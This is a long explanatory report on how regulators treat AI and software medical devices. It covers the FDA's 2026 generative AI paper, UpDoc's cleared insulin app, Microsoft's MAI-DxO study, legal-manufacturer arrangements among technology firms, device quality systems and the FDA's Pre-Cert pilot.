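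On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail, though the firm stands to gain from some of the ideas.

The paper proposes grading a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would score low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would score high, even though the software only supplies words. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction wouldn't lower the score. Advice to patients may score higher than advice to doctors because patients cannot check it. Reviewers would also look at whole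 conversations, since a harmless chat can gradually turn into medical instructions.

For testing, the FDA borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without anyone watching them treat every disease. A company would first run its finished product through large sets of test questions to check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty and answers consistently when someone rewords a question. Missing a heart attack and sending everybody to hospital would both count as failures. The company would then confirm the results with clinical evidence, which might be a review of old cases or, for riskier products, a trial. If a supplier replaced the model, the company could rerun the tests.

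The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, much as Innolitics had proposed. Monitoring could catch faults that appear only in use, but by then patients would already have relied on the product. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### UpDoc and other authorised devices

In June 2026 UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", a phrase quoted by the law firm Steptoe. The health department says no such software exists. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms to UpDoc's app by voice or text, and it tells them what dose of insulin to take.

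The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin-dosing app in December 2025. According to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health professional sets the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Fixed software then calculates each dose from those settings. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. UpDoc needed no clinical study, only usability tests and software documentation, because the FDA accepted an older insulin-dosing program as the app's predicate. The agency classified the app as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators.

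The contradiction probably arises because the health department seems to regard UpDoc as a calculator that users enter data into by conversation, while UpDoc advertises the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) favours a similar interpretation, but notes that UpDoc's announcement could conceivably refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

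UpDoc's design prevents a language model from inventing a dose, but the model can still record the wrong facts. If a patient says that her glucose is 115 and the app records 150, the calculator will base the dose on the wrong number. The public summary gives no error rate for this step. UpDoc is also an example of how AI companies can supply models for a medical product without making the product themselves. The press reported in 2024 that it used models from OpenAI and Google, but UpDoc is the company that answers to the FDA.

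In September 2026 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to DeepHealth software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but its output is a marked location on an image, which reviewers know how to test. Software from Harrison.ai that drafts whole radiology reports has only a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026), which brings faster attention from the FDA but no permission to sell. Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation.

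### Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a research system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. The agents propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another before settling on an answer. If regulators are to judge AI systems somewhat as medicine judges doctors, the study provides some of the most striking test results so far.

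The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the cases were turned into a simulation. The doctor or AI system starts with little information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the doctor or AI system orders a test that the original article never mentioned, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case.

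MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Generalist doctors working alone got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without, according to the Korean news report *Microsoft Unveils Medical Diagnostic Tool MAI-DxO* (Park, 2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Microsoft also reported that diagnosis with MAI-DxO cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as with existing systems.

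The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors in Complex Cases* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch, makes this point and attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models. The best results came from systems using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The choice of model matters to regulators because a product could score quite differently with a different one.

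Simulated cases are still useful evidence because they let a company test hundreds of situations without endangering anyone, including rare diseases that might never appear in a trial. Every participant gets the same cases, and the company can repeat the test whenever the model changes. The company can also test whether a system asks for the right information, which it cannot do with an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

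But the journal's cases all describe sick people with an established diagnosis, so the FDA could not use a score on them to judge how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person, and a symptom app would have many healthy users. The Gatekeeper answers clearly and accurately, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine or understate how much he drinks. Since the cases came from a published journal, a regulator would want to know whether the models were trained on them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better.

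Evidence from real records suggests a smaller advantage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of an OpenAI reasoning model that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published in April 2026, also in *Science*. In one experiment with 76 actual emergency cases, the model gave the right diagnosis at triage, or something very close, 67% of the time, against 55% for doctors. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results may differ for several reasons. Microsoft has now arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at the same Boston hospital, which should give regulators more useful evidence than another simulation would.

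### Whether device law should cover chatbots

The best argument for leaving health chatbots outside device law is access. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom cannot see a doctor that day, or cannot afford one, and would otherwise search the web or do nothing. If every medical answer needed clearance, companies might block medical questions. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA oversight of actual devices but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to apply its framework only to software that the law defines as a device.

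One objection to health chatbots is that a wrong answer can be worse than none. A woman with chest pain may go to bed after a reassuring answer when she might otherwise have called an ambulance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. People act on chatbots' answers whether or not the makers market them for health, and Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight in both cases.

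Supporters of light regulation can point out that people also act on what they read in books and on websites, which the FDA doesn't regulate. Lawsuits and consumer protection law still apply when a company misleads someone. However, a chatbot can collect a user's symptoms and give advice based on them, which a book can't do, and lawsuits come after the injury. Chatbot companies, like wellness firms, don't have to report injuries to the FDA, so nobody knows how many people the answers have harmed or helped.

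Another objection is that review could not keep up, because a company may have a new model by the time the FDA decides on a 510(k). This was a strong argument when review meant studying one fixed version. It is weaker if a company can rerun an agreed set of tests on each new model, as the FDA suggests in its paper, although such tests will miss any failure that nobody thought to test for. Some companies want the FDA involved. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, argued that without the agency's leadership they would face a patchwork of rules.

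On balance, there is a good case for exempting general explanations but a poor one for exempting personal instructions, such as how much insulin to take or whether to go to hospital. The FDA's proposed grading separates the two fairly well. But it would apply only to products that already count as devices, so a general chatbot could give the most dangerous kind of advice without being covered. To change that, the FDA would have to infer a medical purpose from what a chatbot regularly does for its users, regardless of its terms of use, or Congress would have to rewrite the definition of a device.

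## Choosing who will be the legal manufacturer

A technology company that invents a medical device can have another company serve as the legal manufacturer, which answers to the regulator for the device no matter who designed or built its parts. The legal manufacturer applies for permission to sell the device, runs the quality management system, investigates complaints, and reports injuries and recalls.

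Companies cannot freely assign the role of legal manufacturer by contract, because regulators look at what each company does. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the manufacturer of a medical app can be anyone who writes its specifications, designs it, labels it or assembles it from several pieces of software. If a phone company writes the specifications for an app that measures hand tremor in Parkinson's disease and pays a contractor to build it, the phone company is the manufacturer, even though the contractor wrote all the code. The phone company can avoid the role only if another firm takes over all responsibility for making and distributing the app.

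In the European Union, the brand matters more. The manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has one designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A technology firm that puts its logo on a partner's device may therefore take on the partner's duties as manufacturer.

### Five arrangements

The table gives the usual division of work, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who files | Who answers for complaints and recalls | Who controls updates | Who earns the revenue | Example |
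| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the clearance | Technology firm | Technology firm | Technology firm, within device rules | Technology firm | Intel's Health Guide |
| Form a joint company | Joint company | Joint company | Joint company | Both parents, through their shares | Intel and GE |
| Buy a device maker | Acquired company | Acquired company | Acquired company, under its new owner | The buyer | Samsung |
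| License an algorithm | Device maker | Device maker | Device maker decides what goes into the product | Device maker, which may pay the technology firm for the licence | Google and iCAD |
| Supply components or computing | Device maker | Device maker, with the supplier's help | Supplier issues new versions, and the device maker decides which to adopt | Supplier from the part, device maker from the device | Nvidia |

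Apple holds its own clearances for the medical features of its watch, while Verily, a sister company of Google, has developed several devices with established manufacturers.

### Intel's home monitor

Intel, the chip maker, at first chose to be the manufacturer itself. Its Health Guide was a home device for people with chronic illnesses, linked to a website where clinicians could follow their condition. Intel applied for 510(k) clearance in its own name and received it on 27 June 2008, after a 99-day review, according to 510k Database's *K080798*. The FDA put the product in class II, as equipment that transmits physiological signals. Intel based its case on the device meeting recognised technical standards, not on clinical performance data, according to the FDA (2008) file on the application.

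As the manufacturer, Intel could decide when to change the Health Guide, but it needed clearance for some changes. It applied to modify the device on 21 October 2008 and received clearance 36 days later, according to the 510k Database's *K083115 MODIFICATION TO INTEL HEALTH GUIDE, MODEL PHS6000*.

Intel's monitor, the Health Guide, reached patients. Intel named Providence Life Services, which runs retirement homes, as one of the buyers. Providence wanted to monitor people with heart failure who had just left hospital, hoping that fewer would have to go back. By August 2010 the Health Guide was on sale in six countries, and Intel had announced pilots in three more.

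That month Intel and General Electric agreed to combine their home health businesses in a company that they would own equally. According to GE and Intel's *GE, Intel to Form New Healthcare Joint Venture* (2010), Intel contributed the Health Guide and a handheld reader for people with dyslexia or poor sight. GE contributed QuietCare, which monitors elderly people's movements and alerts their carers to changes, as well as long experience of patient monitoring and a worldwide distribution network. The partners cited a forecast that home monitoring in Europe and North America would grow from $3 billion in 2009 to $7.7 billion in 2012.

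The joint company, Intel-GE Care Innovations, started work in 2011. GE left some time after December 2015. The trade site Telehealth and Telecare Aware noticed the change when a press release began calling the business a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel (Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Care Innovations’ ‘record growth in 2015’; replaces CEO; GE departs partnership*). PRA Health Sciences, which runs drug trials, bought Care Innovations at the end of 2019. Intel may already have sold the business by then, since the merger notice listed a Hong Kong financial company as the owner (Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Care Innovations sold to PRA Health Sciences; launches COVID-19 patient monitoring program*).

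MergerLinks (2020) gives the price as $141 million, while PRA's accounts, as edgar.tools reproduces them, appear to show $159 million after subtracting the cash that came with the business. PRA adapted the monitoring system for people with COVID-19. In February 2021, ICON, another company that runs trials, agreed to buy PRA for about $12 billion (ICON, 2021). It is unclear whether anyone still sells the system in 2026.

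Intel's main problem seems more likely to have been commercial than regulatory, since the FDA cleared the Health Guide in a little over three months without clinical data. Neither parent appears to have explained publicly why it left. Microsoft and GE similarly announced a joint company for health data software, Caradigm, in 2011, and Microsoft later sold its stake to GE, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft sells its stake in Caradigm to GE Healthcare*. These two cases show a weakness of joint companies, though they don't prove that such companies fail. Hospitals need support for years, and either parent may lose interest during that time.

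### Samsung's purchases

Samsung bought companies that were already device manufacturers. In December 2010 it agreed to buy 43.5% of Medison, a South Korean maker of ultrasound machines, from a private equity firm. *Samsung buys local medical equipment maker* (2010) describes this as a controlling stake, and PharmAsia News' *Samsung Of S. Korea Buys Device-Maker Medison For $262.8 Million* gives the price as about $262.8 million. In January 2013 Samsung bought NeuroLogica, a Massachusetts company known for portable CT scanners, which hospital staff can bring to patients too ill to move. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Imaging Technology News' *Acquisition to strengthen Samsung’s growing medical equipment business* (2013).

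A company that buys a device maker gets products already on the market, hospital customers, and staff who know how to deal with regulators. It also takes on responsibility for machines sold years earlier, including any undiscovered faults. The acquired company can remain the legal manufacturer, so the buyer's phone engineers don't have to start working under device rules.

Both businesses were still operating in 2026. Medison was selling in 110 countries by 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Samsung Medison*. In March 2026 Samsung combined its American imaging businesses into Samsung HME America, which sells ultrasound, X-ray and CT equipment. Samsung Healthcare USA (2026) describes the unit as the worldwide manufacturing centre for Samsung's mobile CT scanners. Samsung has also acquired Sonio, a French company whose AI helps detect fetal abnormalities on ultrasound, according to AuntMinnie,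 a radiology news site.

Samsung has lasted much longer in this market than Intel did, but it's hard to say how much its consumer technology helped, because the two companies it bought were already making ultrasound machines and portable scanners.

### Google's licence to iCAD

In November 2022 Google licensed its mammography AI to iCAD, an American company that already sold software for finding breast cancer. In a study Google published in *Nature* in 2020, the model had done better than radiologists on old mammograms. Google left iCAD most of the work of turning the model into a product. iCAD would validate the model and build it into its own products, according to Google's *Partnering with iCAD to improve breast cancer screening*. iCAD would also sell those products, according to AuntMinnie's *iCAD and Google Health ink strategic development and commercialization agreement*.

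Healthcare Dive reported that the original deal was for five years and that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. iCAD also agreed to deliver its software through Google's cloud service, so Google could earn money from the partnership even if no product contained Google's model.

In August 2023 the companies expanded the agreement. *iCAD, Google Health Expand Integration of AI Breast Cancer Screening* (Pennic, 2023) reports that iCAD gained the right to use Google's AI for 20 years as an independent reader of two-dimensional mammograms, wherever regulators approved it. In Britain, for example, two people normally read each mammogram separately, and an AI reader could replace one of them. This is a much bigger role than marking suspicious areas for a radiologist, and regulators would probably want stronger evidence for it.

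In the last quarter of 2024, iCAD received FDA clearance for ProFound Detection 4.0. But four years after the licence, there seems to be no public confirmation that this or any other cleared product contains Google's model, so it is unclear whether the model has reached any patients through iCAD.

RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, has since bought Google's partner iCAD through its subsidiary DeepHealth. *RadNet’s Wholly-Owned Subsidiary, DeepHealth, Completes Acquisition of iCAD* (Axente, 2025) dates the completion to 17 July 2025, and BioWorld's *Radnet doubles down on breast cancer with $103M Icad buy* puts the price at $103 million. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software in September 2026.

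DeepHealth's purchase of iCAD could help Google by giving iCAD's products a larger owner. iCAD had customers at more than 1,500 sites, and RadNet expected the combined business to handle over 10 million mammograms a year (AuntMinnie's *RadNet subsidiary DeepHealth acquires iCAD*). However, DeepHealth already had its own breast screening software and has since added Gleamer, which also sells breast AI (AuntMinnie's *RadNet acquires Gleamer to expand DeepHealth's AI portfolio*). It therefore has several alternatives to Google's model. iCAD is not tied to Google for distribution either, since it agreed to offer its software through a Microsoft network that connects more than 17,000 American healthcare facilities (AuntMinnie's *iCAD partners with Microsoft on mammography suite integration*).

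### Components, clouds and off-the-shelf software

Nvidia is less directly involved with patients than Google. It sells computers and software for processing live video and sensor data, which device makers build into their own products. Medtronic, for example, has worked with Nvidia on GI Genius, a system that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. Cosmo, which makes GI Genius, is its legal manufacturer, so Nvidia can earn money from its platform without having to show that the system finds polyps.

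A device maker that builds a similar system on an Nvidia computer must set requirements for the computer, assess the supplier and test its own software on that hardware. If Nvidia releases a faster driver, the device maker can keep the old one until it has tested the new one. If a doctor complains that the picture froze, the device maker has to investigate, even if it suspects a fault in the driver. Nvidia may write the fix, but the device maker decides whether to send it to hospitals and whether to report it to the FDA.

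Makers of general-purpose components don't have to register with the FDA or follow its quality system rule, so the agency's public databases are a poor guide to how many devices contain Nvidia's technology or how many patients those devices have reached. Intel also supplies healthcare companies, and says more than 4,000 partners across all industries build on its chips.

Operating systems and databases are usually off-the-shelf software, which a device maker buys or downloads but whose maintenance it doesn't control. The FDA has separate guidance on how to document such software in an application. The device maker remains responsible for the whole device, including the parts it can't inspect. It has to know which version of the software it uses, consider what would happen to a patient if that software failed, and add protection where the danger is serious. For instance, an infusion pump might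 need an independent safety circuit that stops the flow if the operating system crashes.

A cloud company that only hosts a medical app is not its manufacturer, and neither is the wireless carrier or the provider of the developer's tools. But a company that sells access to the medical function itself, for example through a website subscription, is a manufacturer. Google can host iCAD's software without becoming its manufacturer, but if Google offered hospitals its own subscription service that read mammograms for signs of cancer, it would need its own clearance.

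### Phone makers and app stores

A phone's maker generally has no device duties for another company's medical app, even if the app controls an insulin pump. The FDA bases this on intended use, because a company that sells a phone for calls, photographs and general computing does not intend it as a medical device. The FDA treats the phone as a component of the medical app. The company would lose this exemption if it advertised the phone itself for a medical purpose. The exemption also doesn't cover medical apps that the phone maker designs, so Apple can be the manufacturer of its own electrocardiogram app but not of another company's glucose app on the same phone.

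The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* does not treat companies that run app stores as device manufacturers, because they only distribute software. This is sensible, since a store's staff could not realistically check the clinical evidence for every medical app. If the law made stores responsible for these apps, Apple and Google might remove most of them.

The weakness of the phone exemption is that an app's manufacturer is responsible for how its software works on a phone it doesn't control. The FDA requires the manufacturer to validate the app together with the platform it runs on, but the phone maker decides when to change the operating system, and updates have sometimes broken medical apps. A small company that makes a glucose app can test early versions of an update and warn its users, but it can't make Apple or Google delay the release.

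European rules give app stores somewhat more to do. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of EU member states, set out three possible roles in the MDCG's *Guidance on Safe Making Available of MDSW Apps on Online Platforms* (2025):

- A store that only connects users with other companies' apps is an intermediary. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires it to act on reports of illegal apps and make an effort to check developers' details.
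- A store that takes over an app and supplies it directly to users is a distributor under device law, and must check that the app complies.
- A store based in the EU that does the same with an app from outside the EU is an importer, which has further duties.

The guidance, which is not legally binding, also recommends a separate category for medical apps so that patients can distinguish them from lifestyle apps. The law firm Matheson still expects regulators to consider investigating stores as well as developers. It sees Ireland's regulator as important because the major app platforms have their European operations there. According to Matheson's *App Stores may be Subject to EU Medical Device Regulatory Frameworks* (2025), penalties could include an order to remove an app or a fine of up to 6% of the platform's worldwide turnover.

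### Is supplying safer than owning?

Supplying a device maker carries less regulatory risk than being the legal manufacturer. As iCAD's supplier, Google does not have to file an application for iCAD's products or investigate complaints about them. A supplier's engineers can also keep releasing new versions every week, because the device maker chooses which ones to use. For a company with one promising algorithm and no regulatory staff, supplying saves a lot of money.

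A supplier still takes on some of the burden through contracts. The device maker must control what it buys, so it may ask to audit the supplier, be told of every change, and get support for an old version long after other customers have stopped using it. American courts can also hold a supplier liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in designing a product that proved dangerous because of how the component was integrated.

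The larger drawback is that the partner controls the timing. iCAD could decide which products to improve first and when to apply for clearance, and its new owner can now change those priorities. The partner also deals with the hospitals. If radiologists find that a licensed model misses a certain kind of tumour, they complain to the device maker. The technology firm needs that information to improve its model, but may get it late or not at all.

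Intel's speed as a legal manufacturer is a poor guide to how long Google would have taken in that role. Intel's Health Guide transmitted measurements to a clinician, whereas Google's mammography model judges whether a woman may have cancer. Google would have needed much more evidence than Intel did and might have taken just as long as iCAD. Being the legal manufacturer also didn't save Intel's business.

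Whether supplying is a good choice depends mostly on how many customers the supplier has. Nvidia can sell the same platform to competing device makers, so it loses little if one of them delays a product. A firm that licenses an algorithm to a single partner risks much more, so it should probably insist on filing deadlines, access to error data, and the right to take the algorithm elsewhere if the partner is sold. Google may have negotiated such terms with iCAD, but the companies have not published the full contract.

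## Building a quality system, and the attempt to certify companies instead of products

A technology firm that decides to be the legal manufacturer needs a quality management system. Most software teams already have part of one, since they keep every version of the code, review each other's changes, run automated tests and log bugs. But they usually lack a written account of how each piece of code affects patient safety, clear enough for a stranger to check years later.

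### The records behind one small feature

In the earlier example, an engineer found that a heart-rate app missed arrhythmias in people who wore their watches loosely. Suppose her team decides to detect a loose strap and tell the user to tighten it. Besides writing and reviewing the code, the team keeps records like these:

| Record | Entry for the strap message |
| --- | --- |
| User need | Users can tell when the app has not checked their heart rhythm |
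| Requirement | After ten minutes of poor signal, the message appears within one minute |
| Risk | A user takes a missing result for a healthy one and does not see a doctor |
| Risk control | The app withholds its "no irregular rhythm" result for that period |
| Verification | An automated test plays back a poor signal and checks the message and the withheld result |
| Validation | Typical customers wear the watch loosely and explain what they think the message means |
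| Approval | Named reviewers sign the change and record whether it needs a new 510(k) |

The user need and the requirement help catch different mistakes, even though they look like duplicates. Developers check the code against the requirement (verification) and the product against the need (validation). The message could appear on time in every test and still fail validation because users think it is about comfort.

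The risk entries follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The team lists the ways the feature could hurt somebody, including when it works as designed. For example, the strap message could appear so often that people ignore it or stop wearing the watch. The team then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Device regulation expert Adrienne Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA's proposed grading of generative AI takes a similar approach.

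ISO 14971 ranks a safer design first among the possible remedies, then a protective measure, and a warning to the user last. The strap message is only a warning, so the team has to ask whether the design could be safer. This leads them to the idea of withholding the reassuring result, which probably protects users better than the message does. A team working from a one-line ticket might never have thought of it.

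IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining device software, determines how detailed the records must be. It grades software from A to C by the worst injury a failure could cause. When grading, the team assumes the software will fail, because nobody can estimate the odds of an undiscovered bug the way engineers estimate wear on a metal part. A missed arrhythmia can lead to a stroke, so this app would probably get a C unless some safeguard outside the software reduced the risk. The team would then have to document the design of each unit of code. It would also have to list any outside code in the app, such as a free signal-processing library, and review the known bugs in that code.

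Every requirement and risk control has a number, and each test lists the numbers of those it covers. An inspector can start from the risk of a stroke and find the test result that addresses it. An engineer who wants to delete an odd-looking test two years later can find out why it exists.

Before approving the change, the reviewers check more than the new code. In its 2022 report on software companies, the FDA listed good practices that include rerunning old tests after every change and planning how to return to an earlier version. Restoring the old version would make the software miss those arrhythmias again, so the team needs to decide beforehand which faults would justify going back.

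Suppose that after release, a man with a tattooed wrist emails to say that the strap message never goes away. Support staff at a web company might suggest the other wrist and close the ticket. At a device company, they must recognise the email as a complaint, and somebody must decide whether the fault could have hurt him and whether to tell the FDA. The team then checks whether its risk analysis included tattoos, which can block an optical sensor. One measure on the FDA's list is the share of product problems that the company had already identified as risks. If customers report ten problems and the team had foreseen four, the score is 40%, and the team should probably look for other risks it missed.

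### The 2026 rule and short development cycles

The FDA's quality rule of February 2026 replaced most of the agency's own requirements with ISO 13485, which regulators in Europe, Canada and elsewhere already used. A company that sells in several countries can now use largely the same quality system for all of them, but an ISO 13485 certificate doesn't exempt it from FDA inspections.

For design, ISO 13485 requires a plan, written inputs and outputs, reviews, verification, validation and control of changes. The standard doesn't limit a team to one pass through this list, although people often read it as a timetable that puts months of work on requirements before any coding. IEC 62304, moreover, expressly leaves the choice of development method to the manufacturer. The US standards body AAMI has published guidance on combining agile development, in which teams work in short cycles, with the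 device standards.

A team could do this in two-week cycles. At the start of each cycle, it picks a few features, writes their requirements and updates the risk analysis. Engineers write tests alongside the code, and the version-control system blocks any change that doesn't have both a passing test and a named reviewer's approval. Software can then produce the table linking requirements to tests. Each cycle produces a working internal version, but customers get a new version only after the team has validated it and finished the approvals, perhaps every two or three months.

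ISO 13485 also requires a company to validate the software it uses to run its quality system, so the team has to show that this software blocks untested changes. Having the discipline to keep records during development is a bigger problem. A team that leaves them until just before release has to reconstruct the reasons for its decisions from memory, and its risk analysis comes too late to change the design.

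Between 2017 and 2022, FDA staff saw companies that develop digital health products combine device work with fast development practices such as agile methods, automated testing and frequent integration of new code. They also saw better tools for A/B testing different versions of a device already in use.

The rule suits generative AI less well. Lenz points out that a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative model's performance can drift without any distinct change. She thinks the rule may need updating. Testable requirements are also hard to write for software that words its answer differently each time. Lenz argues that the FDA should have dealt with this question before discussing how to assess risk.

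A quality system also can't show that the medical idea is sound. If the requirement was wrong, a team could keep perfect records for an arrhythmia detector that misses half of all arrhythmias. Regulators therefore ask for clinical evidence too, which one former Google executive was slow to understand.

### AliveCor's extra year

Vic Gundotra had led major projects at Microsoft and Google before becoming chief executive of AliveCor, which makes portable electrocardiogram (ECG) recorders. In late 2017 the company released KardiaBand, a $200 Apple Watch strap that takes an ECG. It was the first Apple Watch accessory to get FDA clearance, which took about two years of work with the agency. A first version had won approval in Europe but never in the United States.

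Gundotra said in Business Insider's *Former Google exec Vic Gundotra had a 'painful' two-year process* that his own mistakes had added a year and probably doubled the length of the process. He said he had been "grossly misinformed about how medicine works". The FDA was not interested in slide decks or a technology executive's assurances. He said, "They don't care about your word. They care about clinical evidence."

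The clearance also limited what AliveCor's software could report. Doctors were free to diagnose any condition from a KardiaBand recording, but the software could automatically report only a normal rhythm or possible atrial fibrillation. AliveCor needed another clearance for the software to report any other condition. The company had chosen atrial fibrillation because it was the most common arrhythmia.

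Gundotra did not list his mistakes in the interview, so it is hard to say how much of the lost year went to evidence and how much to paperwork or redesign. AliveCor was not new to regulation, since it had already sold an FDA-cleared ECG recorder for phones, but perhaps that experience mattered less than the habits of the person in charge.

Apple had been asking the FDA questions since at least 2015. That year Michael O'Reilly, who worked on health projects at Apple, emailed an official to request a brief call about apps that provide a diagnosis. MobiHealthNews, a trade site, obtained the emails through a freedom of information request. Even a brief call can keep a company from spending a year gathering the wrong evidence.

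### The idea of Pre-Cert

In July 2017, while AliveCor was waiting for its clearance, the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot, known as Pre-Cert, in search of an easier route for software. The agency would examine how a company designed and tested software, and a company that earned its trust would then face less review of each product, or none. Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work, hoped this would attract software companies that had never made devices, according to Medtech Insight's *Software At The Speed Of Trust*.

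The idea had some merit. An application for a software device describes how the company writes, tests and maintains its code, and much of that description is the same for all of its products. If the FDA checked this material once per company, reviewers could spend their time on what was specific to each device.

*Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (Mezher, 2018) reports that the agency chose nine participants in September 2017. Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Verily were technology companies or closely tied to one, while Johnson & Johnson and Roche were established healthcare companies. The other three were Pear Therapeutics, which made apps that doctors prescribe; Phosphorus, a genetic testing company; and Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software.

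FDA staff spent two days at each company, and in January 2018 the participants discussed their experience at a public workshop. Most were enthusiastic. Jennifer Newberger, a lawyer at Apple, said the agency was really trying to create something new for software. But she and Roche's Danelle Miller said it was hard to separate existing duties such as keeping design records. Diane Johnson of Johnson & Johnson asked how the FDA would enforce the rules against certified companies, and Patel replied that the agency did not yet have a precise idea.

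By January 2019 the FDA had a fuller model, in which it would appraise the company, decide how much review a product needed, carry out a shortened review where necessary, and monitor the product in use. The pilot covered only software that was a medical device by itself, so the code inside a pacemaker, for example, was excluded.

### What an excellence appraisal involved

The FDA called its examination of a company an excellence appraisal and looked for five qualities: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. At least five FDA specialists, in software, clinical medicine, premarket review, compliance and business operations, spent three or four days with the company, at its offices or at the agency's headquarters (FDA, 2019).

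In an ordinary audit, inspectors check whether staff follow the company's procedures. Here, staff took the FDA team through the development of a real product and showed figures on whether each step worked. A company might, for instance, track how many of its bug fixes last. If engineers close 200 bugs and later reopen 10, the success rate is 95%. The most mature companies could also give examples of changing a product or process because of such a figure. The FDA found that it learned more from these figures than from written procedures alone.

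Companies were hard to compare because they defined and calculated their figures differently. The agency collected more than 250 overlapping measures and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and failed releases. It had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid restricting the design too early. As a result, the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

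Fixed measures would have created a different problem, because a company whose certificate depends on a low complaint rate has a reason to make complaining harder. The FDA would have needed a way to detect this, such as comparing a company's figures with independent reports from hospitals.

### The comparison with ordinary reviews

The FDA first tried the method on applications it had already decided. Staff combined the product-specific parts of each application with a mock appraisal summary based on the site visits and public comments. Experienced reviewers then said whether they could reach a decision from this material. The FDA reported in 2019 that they generally could.

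This was weak evidence. The summaries were mock-ups, and a reviewer who feels able to decide may still decide wrongly. The 2019 update did not say how many applications the reviewers saw or how often their conclusions matched the original ones. Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019) reported that at least one critic thought the update left some of the most important questions open, including whether the scheme gave certain companies an unfair advantage. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, told an international meeting in September 2019 that firm conclusions would require more appraisals (*U.S. FDA Update*).

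In its final report of 2022, the FDA was less positive about the summaries. Reviewers could use either a short statement that the company was certified, which they would accept without further checking, or a detailed report that they could examine closely. Summaries between the two "prompted more questions than they answered", especially among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. This is understandable, because a careful reviewer who reads that a company's testing is good will want to see the tests. But *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) observed that a detailed report might be as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

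The agency also planned a better test on new applications. One team would receive the appraisal findings and a shortened file, and could ask for specific items from the full application if it found gaps. The official decision would rest on the full application. *Software Precertification Program* (2019) set out this plan and said the FDA would consider the model confirmed once it had gone several applications without needing changes, a point the pilot never reached. The final report contains no count of how often the two kinds of review agreed, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* had earlier found it unclear how many companies, and of what type, were taking part in the tests.

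### Why the pilot failed

One obstacle was the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The FDA therefore stopped at nine participants, although in principle it could have sought approval for more. It later let other companies volunteer as test cases.

The choice of the De Novo route further reduced the number of suitable products. The FDA hoped to write parts of the appraisal into the special controls for each new device type. Its legal plan for the pilot, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), explained how the appraisal records would supply part of the application. But the route required participants to have a new kind of software ready to submit during the pilot, and few did. Apple obtained De Novo authorisation for two watch features in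 2018, but through ordinary reviews.

Another problem was that special controls written for the pilot would also apply to companies outside it. Suppose Tidepool had won authorisation for a new kind of diabetes app, and the special controls required its maker to send the FDA regular figures on software defects. A competitor that had never joined the pilot would have had to send them too. In 2019 the agency had suggested that some controls might apply only to companies that opted for certification, but by 2022 it had concluded that the pilot's controls would apply to other companies as well.

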